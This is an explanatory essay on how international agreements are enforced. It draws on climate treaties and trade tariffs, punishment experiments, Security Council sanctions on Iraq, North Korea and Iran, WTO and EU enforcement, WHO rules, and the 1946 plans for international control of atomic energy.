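One alternative is to punish states in some other area where they have more to lose. The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty to protect the ozone layer, does this by banning trade between members and non-members in chemicals that destroy ozone, such as CFCs, and in products that contain them. As of 2008, according to Barrett, members had never had to impose the ban, because the threat of it had been enough. The threat was credible because members had their own reason to carry it out. If they had kept buying from non-members, production would have moved to those countries. When Russia, already a member, seemed likely to break its obligations, the other members hinted at trade restrictions, and this worked too.

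The campaign against CFCs, which Assadi cites as successful coordination without a world government, involved a good deal of coercion. The treaty also offered rewards: by July 2007, rich members had put $2.27 billion into a fund that paid poor members for the costs of complying. Conditions were unusually favourable as well. Ozone loss harmed every country, substitutes for CFCs were fairly cheap, and the companies that made CFCs were the best placed to sell the replacements.

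The Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty on greenhouse gases, had a much weaker penalty. A country that exceeded its limit in one period was supposed to make up the excess, plus 30 per cent, in the next. But the penalty in effect depended on that country's cooperation, because it also had to agree to its next limit. It could insist on a generous one, or miss the target again and carry the shortfall forward.

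Trade penalties can give the ten-state game two stable outcomes, a coalition of four and a coalition of all ten. If each member imposes a tariff that costs every outsider 0.4 and costs the members nothing, a state with seven others already inside gains 4.5 by joining and 4.2 by staying out. With only six others inside, it gains 3.5 by joining and 3.6 by staying out. The difficulty is getting from four members to seven, after which the remaining states will want to join.

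In *Climate Clubs* (2015), the economist William Nordhaus works out a detailed scheme of this kind. Club members would all make polluters pay at least an agreed price for each ton of carbon dioxide, and would put a uniform tariff on everything they import from non-members. Nordhaus simulated the choices of 15 countries and regions under 44 combinations of carbon price and tariff.

| Agreed carbon price per ton | Result |
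|---|---|
| Any price, no tariff | Nobody joins |
| $12.50 or $25 | Everyone joins at low tariffs, of about 2 or 3 per cent |
| $50 | A 5 per cent tariff achieves over 90 per cent of the possible gains |
| $100 | Some stay out even at 10 per cent, the highest tariff tested |

Nordhaus's example of the United States shows why a small tariff can have such a large effect. He assumes that the price is $25 and that the other high-income countries have joined. Without tariffs, the United States would lose $1.2 billion a year by joining and gain $7.0 billion by staying out, because it would benefit from other countries' cuts. With a 4 per cent tariff, it would gain $35.5 billion by joining and lose $8.6 billion by staying out. When he started his simulations with Kyoto's original members and no tariff, cooperation always collapsed. Foreign Affairs' *How to Fix Failing Global Climate Accords* (2020)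 blames the same reliance on voluntary arrangements for the weakness of the 2015 Paris accord.

Most of the American gain from joining the climate club comes from the tariffs that the United States would charge outsiders. Nordhaus makes the big assumption that outsiders would not retaliate, and proposes changing trade law to prohibit retaliation. Barrett warns that countries would see harsh trade restrictions as illegitimate if the climate agreement behind them was unfair, which might lead to a trade war. Nordhaus also stresses the danger to the trading system, and offers the club as an extended example rather than a specific treaty proposal.

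A more basic limit is that cutting emissions becomes much more expensive as the carbon price rises, while the penalty for staying outside the club does not rise with it. At $100, many countries therefore prefer to pay the tariffs. This makes trade penalties best suited to gradual dangers that involve many trading countries and require a moderate sacrifice from each. Nordhaus did not model a catastrophic threshold, beyond which the damage would be unlimited, and says that it would raise different problems. A 5 per cent tariff is also unlikely to deter a government as determined to get a nuclear bomb as Bhutto's was.

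### Overlapping local institutions

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied farmers, herders and fishers who had managed shared water, pasture and fish stocks for generations under rules they made themselves. They monitored one another, or appointed monitors who answered to them. Punishments typically began small and increased if someone kept offending. Ostrom later argued that cities, provinces, companies and states could similarly reduce greenhouse emissions through many overlapping institutions, without waiting for a global treaty. Burning less coal gives a city cleaner air, so it may have a reason to cut emissions even if other cities don't.

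Ostrom's approach fits dangers that can be broken into local pieces, where the people affected can see what their neighbours are doing and each improvement helps. It might even help with dangerous experiments. Universities, funders and equipment suppliers could each refuse to take part, and colleagues may notice things that a foreign inspector would miss. But these checks depend on people who accept the rule. If a government wants the experiments done and controls the universities, funding and suppliers, the local institutions may not stop it. Many of the communities Ostrom studied also needed a national government that at least let them make their own rules.

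### Punishment experiments

Like the princes in Saint-Pierre's congress, purely selfish players would leave it to others to punish free riders. Economists have tested whether people behave this way. Fehr and Gächter, in *Cooperation and Punishment* (2000), had small groups play a contribution game for ten periods in which they could not punish each other and ten in which they could. Ten groups kept the same members throughout. In the other 18, the experimenters changed the members every period, so that players could not benefit later from punishing someone. In an earlier experiment by Ostrom and colleagues, the same people stayed together for an unknown number of periods, which gave them a material reason to build a reputation.

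In the working-paper version of *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments* (Fehr and Gächter, 1999), players punished free riders heavily, even though it cost them money and brought them no material benefit. The further someone fell below the group's standard, the more the others punished them. Masclet, Noussair and colleagues (2001) repeated the experiment in *Monetary and Non-Monetary Punishment in the Voluntary Contributions Mechanism* and found that average contributions rose sharply when players could punish.

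In 2006 Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach tested whether people would choose sanctions. They put 84 people into seven groups of twelve for thirty rounds. Each round, every player chose between an institution with sanctions and one without, then decided how many of 20 tokens to put into that institution's common pot. The experimenters multiplied the pot by 1.6 and shared it equally among the institution's members. With all twelve players in one institution, a player got back only about 0.13 of a token for each token they put in. Players who had chosen sanctions could then spend tokens from a second allowance of 20. Each token they spent either added one token to another member's earnings or took away three.

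Players were reluctant to join the institution with sanctions at first, but by the last round 93 per cent had chosen it. They contributed an average of 19.3 of their 20 tokens and earned 51.4, while the few who chose the other institution contributed 3.2 and earned 41.9. *The competitive advantage of sanctioning institutions revisited* (Lo Iacono, Przepiorka and colleagues, 2023) repeated the experiment with 1,008 people in seven European countries. Five of the seven laboratories met all the criteria the researchers had set in advance. In Oxford, one of the other two, only 64 per cent chose sanctions in the last round. They contributed much more than the rest but earned only slightly more, 42.6 tokens compared with 41.3, probably because the punishments used up most of what they gained by cooperating.

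These experiments are good evidence that people will punish others at their own expense, and that they can come to prefer a system with sanctions once they have seen it work. They also suggest that punishment can cost nearly as much as it saves. They are much weaker evidence about states, because the subjects, mostly students, were anonymous and equally powerful, and each could spend one token to take three from anyone. A state would have to sacrifice more to punish a nuclear power, which could also retaliate. The experiments also had a central enforcer, since the experimenters' software carried out every punishment and nobody could refuse to pay.

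A more important difference seems to be that players who stayed out of the institution with sanctions got no share of its pot, so they had a strong reason to join. In Barrett's model, outsiders do better than members because they receive the benefits anyway. A military alliance or a trade agreement may be able to exclude outsiders from its benefits, as the experiment did, but an agreement to prevent a pandemic would protect outsiders too.

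### Do treaties ask too little?

States seem to keep most of the treaties they sign, although few treaties specify any punishment for breaking them. In the 1990s the legal scholars Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes concluded that governments generally mean to comply. They traced most breaches to ambiguous wording, or to governments that lacked the money, expertise or domestic control to do what they had promised. If they are right, clearer rules and practical help would do more good than sanctions, which might even be counterproductive.

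The political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom replied in 1996 that compliance is high because treaties require little. A state that has promised only what it was going to do anyway has no reason to cheat, so its compliance is little evidence of whether states would keep a demanding treaty without penalties.

Both sides would expect high compliance, so the overall record cannot settle the dispute. Cases where states made difficult promises are more informative, and the climate examples in Barrett mostly favour Downs and his colleagues. Nearly every country joined the UN's framework convention on climate change and compliance was perfect, but the convention did not require anyone to cut emissions. Austria, Denmark, Italy and Luxembourg each pledged to cut theirs by 20 per cent between 1988 and 2005, and all four failed. Canada ratified Kyoto, but in 2005 its emissions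 were 30 per cent above its target and its government had given up on meeting it. Poverty or ambiguity can hardly explain this failure, because Canada is rich and its target was numerical. The Montreal Protocol is harder to classify, because it combined the practical help that Chayes and Chayes recommend with the threats that their critics consider necessary. These few environmental treaties are also a small sample compared with the many treaties covered by statistical studies.

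Barrett thinks both sides neglect the difference between breaking a treaty and not belonging to it. A member can usually withdraw after giving notice, so penalties for breaches are useless if it loses nothing by leaving. The worst breach that penalties have to deter is a member behaving exactly like a non-member. If the others can credibly threaten a penalty large enough to keep a member in the treaty, they can also deter smaller breaches. Barrett concludes that states need penalties both for staying out and for cheating, and that penalties for staying out are harder to provide.

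In the laboratory case, a government that signs the ban but cannot monitor its own scientists mainly needs money and inspectors. A government that signs while planning to cheat would comply only if it expected others to catch and punish it. A government that refuses to sign has not broken any promise, so neither better compliance procedures nor penalties for breach would apply to it.

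## What has happened when international bodies were given power to enforce?

If Downs and his colleagues were right, treaties with penalties should change states' behavior more than treaties without them. Hoffman, Baral and colleagues (2022) assembled the broadest evidence on this in *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*. They went through 24,096 records and found 224 studies that had measured a treaty's effects. Only 82 reported results in enough detail to combine statistically, and these gave 199 estimates covering 53 treaties.

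Treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects. The researchers found no significant effect in the intended direction for treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime matters and security. The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child did worst, and child labour seems to have increased in countries that joined it. The studies linked one of the largest reductions in child labour to a trade treaty, the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT). Poirier and Hoffman suggest in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* that repressive governments may sign human rights treaties for the diplomatic rewards, since breaking them has few consequences.

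The researchers then looked at four features of the treaties outside trade and finance. Complaint procedures, oversight and transparency rules made no detectable difference, but treaties with enforcement mechanisms did better. Mathieu Poirier, one of the researchers, told the magazine Nautilus that an enforcement mechanism meant the possibility of a specific sanction or consequence from a court, committee or other legal authority. Fines and expulsion would both count. The team's protocol, *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, included a plan to compare enforcement mechanisms, which makes it less likely that the researchers found the pattern by trying many comparisons.

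Trade and finance treaties worked whether or not they had an enforcement mechanism. *Strategies for achieving global collective action on antimicrobial resistance* suggests that one reason is that trade rests on reciprocity, which is missing in human rights because one government loses little when another mistreats its own citizens.

The link between enforcement and success is only a correlation. A government that already means to keep a promise loses little by accepting penalties for breaking it, so treaties with penalties may attract governments that would have complied anyway. In 2005 the political scientist Jana von Stein argued that this selection had distorted an earlier estimate of a treaty's effects. *The Constraining Power of International Treaties* (2005) replies that a treaty can both attract willing states and constrain them once they have joined, and that selection explains little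 of the difference between the earlier estimate and hers. Hoffman and colleagues' result also combines five very different fields, so it is weak evidence about whether penalties would stop a government that wants a nuclear weapon.

Two of the review's other findings complicate the case for a global enforcer. Treaties that many countries negotiated tended to achieve less than those with few parties, perhaps because negotiators weaken the text until everyone can accept it. The effects were also largest around the time of signing. According to Hoffman's summary for Democracy Without Borders, studies of ratification found much smaller effects, and studies of a treaty's entry into legal force found none. If legal obligation were the cause, the effects should have grown once the treaties took force.

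Later work has not overturned the review, but the contrast between trade and other areas is more complicated. Gowa and Hicks (2018), in *"Big" Treaties, Small Effects*, had already cited studies finding that some landmark tariff agreements raised trade very little or not at all. A 2023 study found that public reporting under the Paris Agreement works best on the countries most committed to slowing climate change, according to UC San Diego's *Naming and shaming can be effective to get countries to act*. After talks on a plastics treaty collapsed in August 2025, two researchers described a wider "institutional paralysis" in environmental cooperation, with many meetings and little effect (Utrecht University, *Global environmental treaties are paralysed*).

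### The Security Council's powers

Hardly any treaty creates a powerful enforcer, so averages across many treaties cannot show how one would perform. The UN Security Council comes closest in its formal powers. Once it has found a threat to the peace or an act of aggression under Chapter VII of the Charter, it can order every UN member, including those that disagree, to cut trade, transport and diplomatic relations with the offender. If it thinks these measures are inadequate, it can turn to military force. A decision needs votes from nine of the Council's fifteen members and no veto from China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom or the United States.

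Under Article 43 of the UN Charter, members were to sign agreements that placed armed forces at the Security Council's disposal. Military representatives of the five permanent members worked on the plan in 1946 and 1947 but could not agree on its terms. The Soviet Union wanted all five to supply equal forces. The United States thought this would limit each contribution to what the weakest of the five could provide. No state has signed an Article 43 agreement, so when the Council wants to use force against a state, it has to find governments willing to fight.

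In 1950, after North Korea invaded South Korea, the UN Security Council recommended that members help South Korea and put their forces under American command. The Soviet Union would have vetoed any response, but it was boycotting the Council because the Nationalist government in Taiwan still held China's seat. Sixteen countries sent combat troops, and most of the troops were American. After the Soviet delegate returned in August, the Council could do nothing more about the war.

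Forty years later Iraq invaded and annexed Kuwait. The Council imposed a trade embargo within days, and in November 1990 it authorised states to use "all necessary means" if Iraq did not leave by 15 January. The Soviet Union, which had long sold weapons to Iraq but now wanted good relations with the West, voted in favour. China abstained. Cuba and Yemen voted against, and the United States soon cut its aid to Yemen. An American-led coalition then drove Iraq out of Kuwait in about six weeks.

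In both cases one state had invaded another across a recognised line, and the United States was ready to do most of the fighting. No permanent member used its veto, though in the first case this was only because one of them was absent. When the aggressor is a permanent member, the Council can do almost nothing. In February 2022, for example, Russia vetoed a draft resolution that deplored its invasion of Ukraine.

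### Iraq, North Korea and Iran

The Council has had three chances to deal with states caught breaking their nuclear obligations, the first with Iraq. After Iraq's defeat in 1991, the Council made it accept inspections and the destruction of its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes, and kept the embargo in place until it complied. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, uncovered a large secret effort to enrich uranium, removed the material that could have been used in a bomb, and destroyed key buildings and equipment.

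This was physical prevention, and it worked. The American-led team that searched Iraq after the 2003 invasion concluded that the nuclear programme had ended in 1991. But the embargo impoverished ordinary Iraqis for more than a decade, and disarming Iraq did not prevent a war. In March 2003 the head of the IAEA told the Council that his inspectors had found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme. The United States and Britain did not believe this, and they invaded after failing to get the Council's authorisation. The Council could not restrain states so much stronger than Iraq.

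In 1993 the IAEA reported that North Korea had broken its safeguards agreement, which lets inspectors check that nuclear material is not going into weapons. The Security Council only asked North Korea, which had not just lost a war, to cooperate. In 1994 the United States offered fuel oil and two reactors in exchange for a freeze on plutonium production. The freeze held until 2002, when the deal broke down over signs of a separate uranium programme. North Korea expelled the inspectors and announced in January 2003 that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

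The Council first imposed sanctions on North Korea in 2006, after the country tested a nuclear bomb. China and Russia voted for these sanctions and for every later round up to 2017, by which time the Council had banned most of North Korea's main exports and restricted its oil imports. North Korea tested five more nuclear bombs in that period. China, its main trading partner, did not want the country to collapse, and nobody wanted a war with a state whose artillery could hit Seoul. In March 2024 Russia ended the monitoring of the sanctions by vetoing the renewal of the panel of experts that had reported on breaches for 14 years. Britain accuses Russia of using North Korean missiles in Ukraine, which would break the sanctions.

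In Iran's case, diplomats tried to get around the veto. The Council had imposed sanctions in 2006 after the IAEA reported Iran for breaking its safeguards obligations. Under a 2015 deal, Iran accepted strict limits on its nuclear programme and the Council lifted the sanctions. Western governments expected Russia or China to veto any attempt to bring them back, so the deal included a "snapback", described in the United Nations' *Security Council Debates Iran Nuclear Programme amid Dispute over 'Snapback' Sanctions*. Any participant could notify the Council of "significant non-performance", and after 30 days the old sanctions would return unless the Council voted to continue the relief. A permanent member could veto continued relief but not the return of the sanctions. The snapback was more modest than the Baruch Plan, which would have abolished the veto over atomic violations.

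The deal worked at first. Inspectors repeatedly reported that Iran was within the limits, and it began to exceed them only about a year after the United States abandoned the agreement in 2018. Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, and Iran suspended cooperation with the inspectors. Britain, France and Germany triggered the snapback on 28 August, according to Anadolu Agency's *US accuses Russia, China of blocking UN sanctions body to 'protect' Tehran* (2026). The sanctions returned on 27 September.

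Western governments maintain that the snapback took effect, but Russia and China say it never did. They argue that the United States gave up its rights by leaving the deal, and that the three European governments lost theirs by breaking it. According to Mehr News' *Russia, China veto US resolution about Iran sanctions*, they also argue that the Council resolution behind the deal expired on 18 October 2025, so the Council should no longer deal with Iran's nuclear programme.

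Two Council votes in 2026 had different outcomes because the veto applied to only one of them. In March Russia and China objected to holding a meeting about the sanctions. Eleven members voted to go ahead, those two voted against, and Pakistan and Somalia abstained. The veto does not apply to procedural questions, so the meeting took place. On 17 September the Council split the same way over an American draft to extend by one year the mandate of the experts monitoring the sanctions. This time the veto applied and the draft failed. The National's *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring of Iran* (2026) adds that the sanctions committee has no chair and cannot work, and that Russia and China had already rejected eight candidates for the expert panel.

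Under the snapback, permanent members of the Council could not veto the sanctions on Iran, but they could still veto decisions about who would monitor compliance. The sanctions oblige every UN member to freeze Iranian assets and stop selling Iran arms. But a government that prefers to trade can adopt Russia's reading of the law, and the Council has no panel to report on it. According to The Siasat Daily's *Russia, China veto UN bid to monitor Iran sanctions* (2026), Western governments could get around this by setting up their own monitoring team, as they did for North Korea.

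It is also unclear whether the snapback reduced the risk of an Iranian bomb. Iran had agreed in September 2025 to resume inspections but stopped carrying out the agreement once the sanctions returned. The IAEA has been unable to verify the status of 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched close to weapons grade since the bombing in June 2025. By September 2026, a wider war involving the United States and Israel had lasted more than six months and reached a stalemate. That month the IAEA's board referred Iran to the Security Council again, according to *Russia and China oppose push to reactivate UN Iran sanctions committee* (Massoud, 2026).

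### Retaliation at the World Trade Organization

The World Trade Organization (WTO) also avoids the veto by reversing the default, and for most of its history this worked much better than the Iranian snapback. Under the older GATT system, a country that lost a dispute could block the ruling. Since 1995 a ruling has taken effect unless every member, including the winner, agrees to reject it. If the loser does not comply, the WTO can authorise the winner to raise tariffs or suspend other trade benefits, up to roughly the value of the harm it has suffered, but the WTO imposes no penalties itself.

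Retaliation suits members with large markets. The European threat that helped to end the American steel tariffs was credible because American exporters depended on European customers. Antigua and Barbuda, with fewer than 100,000 people, won a case against American restrictions on internet gambling and in 2007 got permission to retaliate by up to $21 million a year. Tariffs on American goods would mainly have hurt the country's own consumers, so WTO arbitrators allowed it to suspend American copyrights and other intellectual property instead. More than a decade later, it had not suspended any, and the United States had not provided the market access that Antigua and Barbuda had won.

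Brazil, a much bigger economy, did better. After it won a case against American cotton subsidies and prepared to retaliate, the United States agreed in 2010 to pay about $147 million a year to support Brazilian cotton farmers, but the subsidies continued. The European Union kept its ban on beef from hormone-treated cattle and put up with American tariffs for over a decade. Retaliation makes breaking a rule expensive, but rich members can sometimes afford it. This may be tolerable for beef, but a financial penalty would be no substitute for a ban on experiments that could kill billions of people.

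The United States has since disabled the appeals stage of the system. Appeals go to a body that normally has seven members and needs three to hear a case. Successive American administrations complained that its judges were exceeding their powers, and from 2017 the United States blocked all new appointments. Since December 2019 the body has had too few members to hear cases. A country that loses at the first stage can now prevent the ruling from taking effect by filing an appeal that cannot be heard. The United States did this after panels ruled in 2022 against a later set of steel and aluminium tariffs.

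The European Union, China and other members responded by setting up a voluntary system of appeal arbitration among themselves. Governments that join can still get binding judgments in disputes with each other, but the system does not bind the United States, which has not joined.

### Fines in the European Union

The European Union enforces its law more reliably than the Security Council enforces sanctions, even though it has no army to coerce its members. If a member ignores a judgment of the EU's Court of Justice, the European Commission, the EU's executive, can ask the court to fine it. The court imposed the first such fine in 2000, charging Greece €20,000 a day for failing to deal with a toxic rubbish dump in Crete. Greece paid, and it closed the dump the following year.

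The EU can collect fines easily because it also gives money to its members. In 2021 the court ordered Poland to pay €1 million a day until it suspended a chamber that disciplined judges. Poland refused, so the Commission deducted the fines from Poland's EU payments. The Commission was also withholding about €35 billion in pandemic recovery grants and loans. Poland abolished the chamber in 2022, though many lawyers doubted that the replacement was independent. In 2024 the court fined Hungary €200 million, plus €1 million a day, over its treatment of asylum seekers. Hungary kept its policy for well over a year while the Commission deducted the fines.

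Besides fines, the EU relies on national judges, who apply its law in ordinary cases. Since the 1960s the Court of Justice has held that EU law overrides conflicting national law, so a company or citizen can use it against a government in that government's own courts. A government that consistently defies the EU has to defy its own judges too, which is partly why the Commission took the Polish government's attempt to control Poland's judges so seriously. No international court has comparable influence over North Korea's judges.

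Large members still get special treatment. The euro's rules required governments to keep their budget deficits below 3 per cent of GDP or eventually face fines. Portugal broke the limit in 2001 and cut its deficit under pressure from the other members. France and Germany broke it repeatedly, but in November 2003 they persuaded enough finance ministers to suspend the procedure against them. When asked in 2016 why France had received more leeway on its deficit, Jean-Claude Juncker, the Commission's president, replied, "Because it is France."

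### Health rules without penalties

The World Health Organization (WHO) has far less power, although the dangers it deals with could be far greater. After the SARS epidemic of 2003, 196 countries accepted revised International Health Regulations, which require them to report dangerous outbreaks and maintain the means to detect them. The regulations are legally binding but carry no penalties, which left the WHO to name and shame governments that ignored it, as *What if states don't listen?* points out. *Navigating Hurdles* lists limited enforcement, weak political commitment, unequal resources and misinformation among the main causes of the regulations' failure in the Covid-19 pandemic. Penalties would have addressed only some of these.

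Even checking compliance depends mostly on goodwill. According to *Adoption of pandemic treaty is historic*, governments assess themselves in annual reports that are easy to manipulate, and outside evaluations are voluntary. The WHO's purely voluntary rules have done no better. In 2010 it adopted a code to discourage rich countries from recruiting health workers whom poor countries needed. Four years later, most of the officials and experts interviewed in four rich countries said the code had led to no significant change in policy, according to *Empirically evaluating the WHO global code of practice on the international recruitment*.

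The WHO's most painful sanction has been the public warning. During the SARS epidemic it advised travellers to avoid Toronto, Beijing and several other places. Canada protested at the damage to Toronto's economy, and the WHO withdrew its advice about the city within a week. Warnings like this can punish a country without anyone having to enforce them, but a government that expects to be punished for reporting an outbreak honestly may decide to hide the next one.

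Even after Covid-19 had killed millions of people, the WHO's members did not give it stronger powers. The World Health Assembly adopted the Pandemic Agreement by consensus in May 2025, a day after a committee had approved it by 124 votes to none, with 11 abstentions. The agreement explicitly denies the WHO's secretariat any authority to direct or change national laws or policies, including by ordering countries to close borders, require vaccination or impose lockdowns. The negotiators included this partly to answer a widespread claim that the agreement would let the WHO take control of countries in an emergency. The United States had already announced that it would leave the WHO, and it left in January 2026.

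The WHO has had some success with bargaining. Indonesia withheld its bird flu samples partly because companies abroad could use them to make vaccines that Indonesians could not afford, and the WHO could not force it to share them. In 2011 WHO members agreed a system in which countries share flu viruses with pandemic potential, and manufacturers that use them promise a share of their vaccines or other benefits in return. The Pandemic Agreement extends this idea to other diseases. But members could not settle the details in time, so they left those to an annex and postponed signing the agreement until the annex was ready.

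### Who complies?

These cases suggest that enforcement binds weak states more than strong ones. The Council disarmed Iraq, but it has never imposed sanctions on a permanent member. Portugal cut its deficit, while France got more time to cut its own. If this is right, stronger enforcement rules might mainly increase the power of states that can already do as they like.

North Korea does not fit this pattern, because it is one of the poorest countries in the world and yet it defied the Council for two decades. It could do so because a powerful neighbour did not want it to collapse, and because attacking it would have brought great harm to South Korea even before it had a bomb. Enforcement seems to depend less on how strong the offender is than on how much punishing it would harm other countries, and whether any of them will accept that harm.

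Strong states also comply more often than the pattern predicts. The United States lifted its steel tariffs and paid Brazil. France paid nearly €78 million after the EU's court penalised it in 2005 for letting fishermen land undersized fish. In 2023, three years after Brexit, Britain paid the EU about £2.3 billion over customs duties it had failed to collect as a member. Russia refused to take part in a case the Netherlands brought over Russia's seizure of a Greenpeace ship. After losing, it still paid €2.7 million in 2019, half of what the tribunal had awarded.

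The sums were small for countries of this size, though, and none of these disputes threatened anything the government considered vital to its security. In 1986, the International Court of Justice ruled that the United States had unlawfully supported rebels in Nicaragua and mined the country's harbours. The United States rejected the judgment and vetoed a Security Council resolution calling on it to comply. A government racing to build a decisive weapon would probably react in a similar way.

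The value a government places on membership explains some outcomes that strength does not. Membership gave Poland and Hungary access to the EU's market and money, and let their citizens live and work across the continent. Neither government tried to leave, even when it was losing a million euros a day. The United States valued the WHO much less, and left. *Retreat, Rebel, Replace, or Reform?* (Romero and Patrick, 2026) finds that the second Trump administration's record on international cooperation varies between institutions and issues and is not a simple rejection. The same administration that left the WHO has pressed the Security Council to enforce sanctions on Iran.

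It is harder to tell whether valued membership makes enforcement work or whether both have the same cause. The EU admits only countries that have already adopted most of its laws, and it expects candidates to be democracies with independent courts. Such countries might keep many of their promises without fines. Poland and Hungary are better evidence, because their governments wanted to break the rules. The penalties may have changed Poland's policy a little, while Hungary refused to comply. The Commission could collect the fines from both by deducting them from the EU funds it was paying them. North Korea receives very little from abroad that could be withheld, and most of that comes from China and Russia.

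## Could states be brought to create a stronger authority?

The Swedish philosopher Torbjörn Tännsjö argued for years that the world needs a democratic world government. In *Global Democracy and the Resort to Despotism*, Tännsjö (2019) attributes its absence to the same collective action problem that makes it desirable. Each country would like the others to carry the burdens while it is exempt, and none will give up its army until it is confident that all the others are doing the same.

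A government that would gladly join but doesn't trust the others looks easier to win over than one that hopes to enjoy the benefits for free, because a treaty can provide that nobody has to act until everybody has signed. But disarmament takes time, and it becomes more dangerous towards the end. Suppose two rivals with 1,000 nuclear weapons each agree to eliminate them in equal steps, and one of them hides ten. This hardly matters at the start, but it gives that state a monopoly once both are supposed to have none. The last steps therefore require either extremely good inspectors or a central force that could defeat a state with ten hidden bombs, and states would have to trust that force before they had disarmed.

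### The plan to own the atom

Governments came closest to solving this problem in 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs. In January the American secretary of state set up a committee led by his deputy, Dean Acheson, and by David Lilienthal, who had run the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public power company. The physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer led its consultants. By March they had written the *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, usually called the Acheson-Lilienthal Report.

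The consultants thought inspection alone would fail. A reactor that generates electricity can also make plutonium for bombs, so if countries could lawfully run such reactors, inspectors would have to work out what each government meant to do with the plutonium. Rival governments would also be tempted to cheat. The consultants proposed taking the dangerous work away from countries. An international Atomic Development Authority would control the world's uranium and thorium, run the mines, refineries and plants that could supply a bomb, and do all the research on atomic explosives. If anyone else opened a uranium mine, that would be a "red light", whatever they said the uranium was for.

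Countries and companies could still do safer work, such as making radioactive tracers for medicine. With a licence, they could also run power reactors on "denatured" fuel, which the consultants believed would be very hard to use in a bomb. They estimated that a government that seized the fuel from one such reactor might need two or three years to make a few weapons. This part of the plan was less safe than it looked, because fuel cannot technically be denatured in this way, though scientists at the time thought it could (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021, *International Control of Powerful Technology*).

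The authority would do its own research, partly to recognise new dangers. The consultants expected a pure police force to fall behind the people it inspected and to have trouble recruiting good scientists. If the authority suspected a site it had no right to enter, it might take its evidence to the International Court, which could ask the government to let the inspectors in.

The plan did not include an army. The consultants accepted that the authority could not defend its plants against the host country, and that any United Nations guard would be little more than a token. They proposed instead to spread the plants and stockpiles among several countries. If one government seized those on its territory, the others would know immediately and would have similar plants within their own borders, so the arms race would start again from roughly equal positions.

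This would have greatly eased the fear of being left defenceless, even without a world army. Of the five steps of enforcement, the authority would have done most of the detecting and some of the physical prevention, and left punishment to states. The method suited atomic bombs because they required rare ores and enormous factories. It would be much less useful against a disease that a small laboratory could make, since another country gains no protection from storing the same disease.

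### Baruch and Gromyko

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Congress trusted, to present the American proposal to the new United Nations Atomic Energy Commission. Baruch said he would not be a "messenger boy" for the Acheson-Lilienthal plan, and rewrote parts of it. On 14 June 1946, he told the commission it had to choose "between the quick and the dead" (Williams 2005, Carnegie Endowment). Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, made a counter-proposal.

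| | Acheson-Lilienthal | Baruch | Gromyko |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uranium mines | The authority runs them | Private industry has a larger role | Countries keep them |
| American bombs | Handed over in stages | Kept through the early stages | Destroyed within three months |
| Punishment | Left largely to other states | Swift and certain, perhaps by atomic attack | Each country punishes violators under its own laws |
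| Security Council veto | No special rule | Abolished for atomic matters | Kept |

Baruch also wanted the process to begin with a survey of Soviet resources, before the United States had revealed anything comparable. Henry Wallace, Truman's secretary of commerce, compared this to a card game in which the Soviet Union had only two cards, its uranium supplies and the progress of its research, and the Americans were asking to see both before deciding whether to go on playing. Gromyko's plan was biased toward the Soviet Union. The United States would have had to destroy its bombs almost at once, and if the Soviet Union then built some in secret, Soviet law would have determined the penalty.

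Baruch put most of his effort into abolishing the veto. Wallace, Acheson and the columnist Walter Lippmann thought this was a mistake, because the veto hardly mattered. If a great power broke the treaty, the only serious punishment would be war, and the other powers could go to war without the Security Council's permission. They seem right about great powers, but the veto has mattered more for weaker states with a protector on the Council, such as North Korea and Iran.

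In December 1946, ten members of the commission voted for Baruch's plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The abstentions defeated the plan because it could not work without the Soviet Union, which also had a veto in the Security Council. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949. The number of nuclear weapons worldwide rose from fewer than 20 in 1947 to more than 10,000 in 1959.

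### Was a deal ever possible?

Zaidi and Dafoe think the plan would have failed for several reasons, any of which might have been enough. Inspections thorough enough to reassure the Americans would have exposed Soviet military secrets, and Soviet leaders saw that exposure as a threat to their country's survival. Many American officials wanted to keep the bomb in case the Soviet army invaded Western Europe, and they expected their monopoly to last for years. By the middle of 1946, both governments were negotiating largely for propaganda.

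*The Resurgent Idea of World Government* claims that the Baruch Plan's authors quietly intended it to fail. The foreword to *The Baruch Plan*, a 1972 House Foreign Affairs Committee study, calls it an early and serious attempt at control. Both descriptions may be partly true, because they fit different people. Zaidi and Dafoe find every sign that Oppenheimer and his colleagues believed in their version, but the people who took it over had mixed motives, including Baruch's desire for recognition.

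The best chance for international control may have come earlier, but it is hard to see how an earlier approach would have made Stalin welcome foreign inspectors, even if it had reduced the mistrust. In 1944 the Danish physicist Niels Bohr urged Churchill and Roosevelt to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb project and start talking about international control. Neither did. Zaidi and Dafoe suspect that Roosevelt, had he lived, would have handled the matter differently from Truman. But the historians Campbell Craig and Sergey Radchenko, whom they cite, think Truman was at first more willing to cooperate with the Soviet Union than Roosevelt had been at the end of his life. Historians also know much less about Soviet decisions than American ones.

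This history fits only part of Tännsjö's explanation. Neither superpower was mainly trying to free-ride, and an agreement between them would have settled most of the matter. They failed to agree because each wanted the other to take the first serious risk. For weapons that could decide a war, getting the two or three strongest governments to join may therefore be a bigger problem than getting 190 to join.

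### Federation by consent

The United States is the best precedent for a voluntary union. In the 1780s the thirteen American states had a common Congress that could not tax, and any one state could block an amendment to change this. The 1787 Philadelphia convention avoided this veto by proposing a new constitution that would take effect among the states that ratified it, once nine had done so. This meant that no state had to join alone or could stop the others by refusing. Rhode Island held out until May 1790, when it ratified by 34 votes to 32, shortly after the US Senate had voted to cut off trade with it.

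A world authority could similarly start with whichever states were willing. Koenig-Archibugi's *The Universal Republic* (2024) allows for this in its proposal for a democratic world state. The state would need enough founding members to protect its citizens from outsiders, and it would have to stay open to new members. This would make the founding much easier, but the government that most needs restraining would probably stay out. The pressure put on Rhode Island would be less effective against Russia or China, because Rhode Island was small, had almost no army, and depended on trade with its neighbours.

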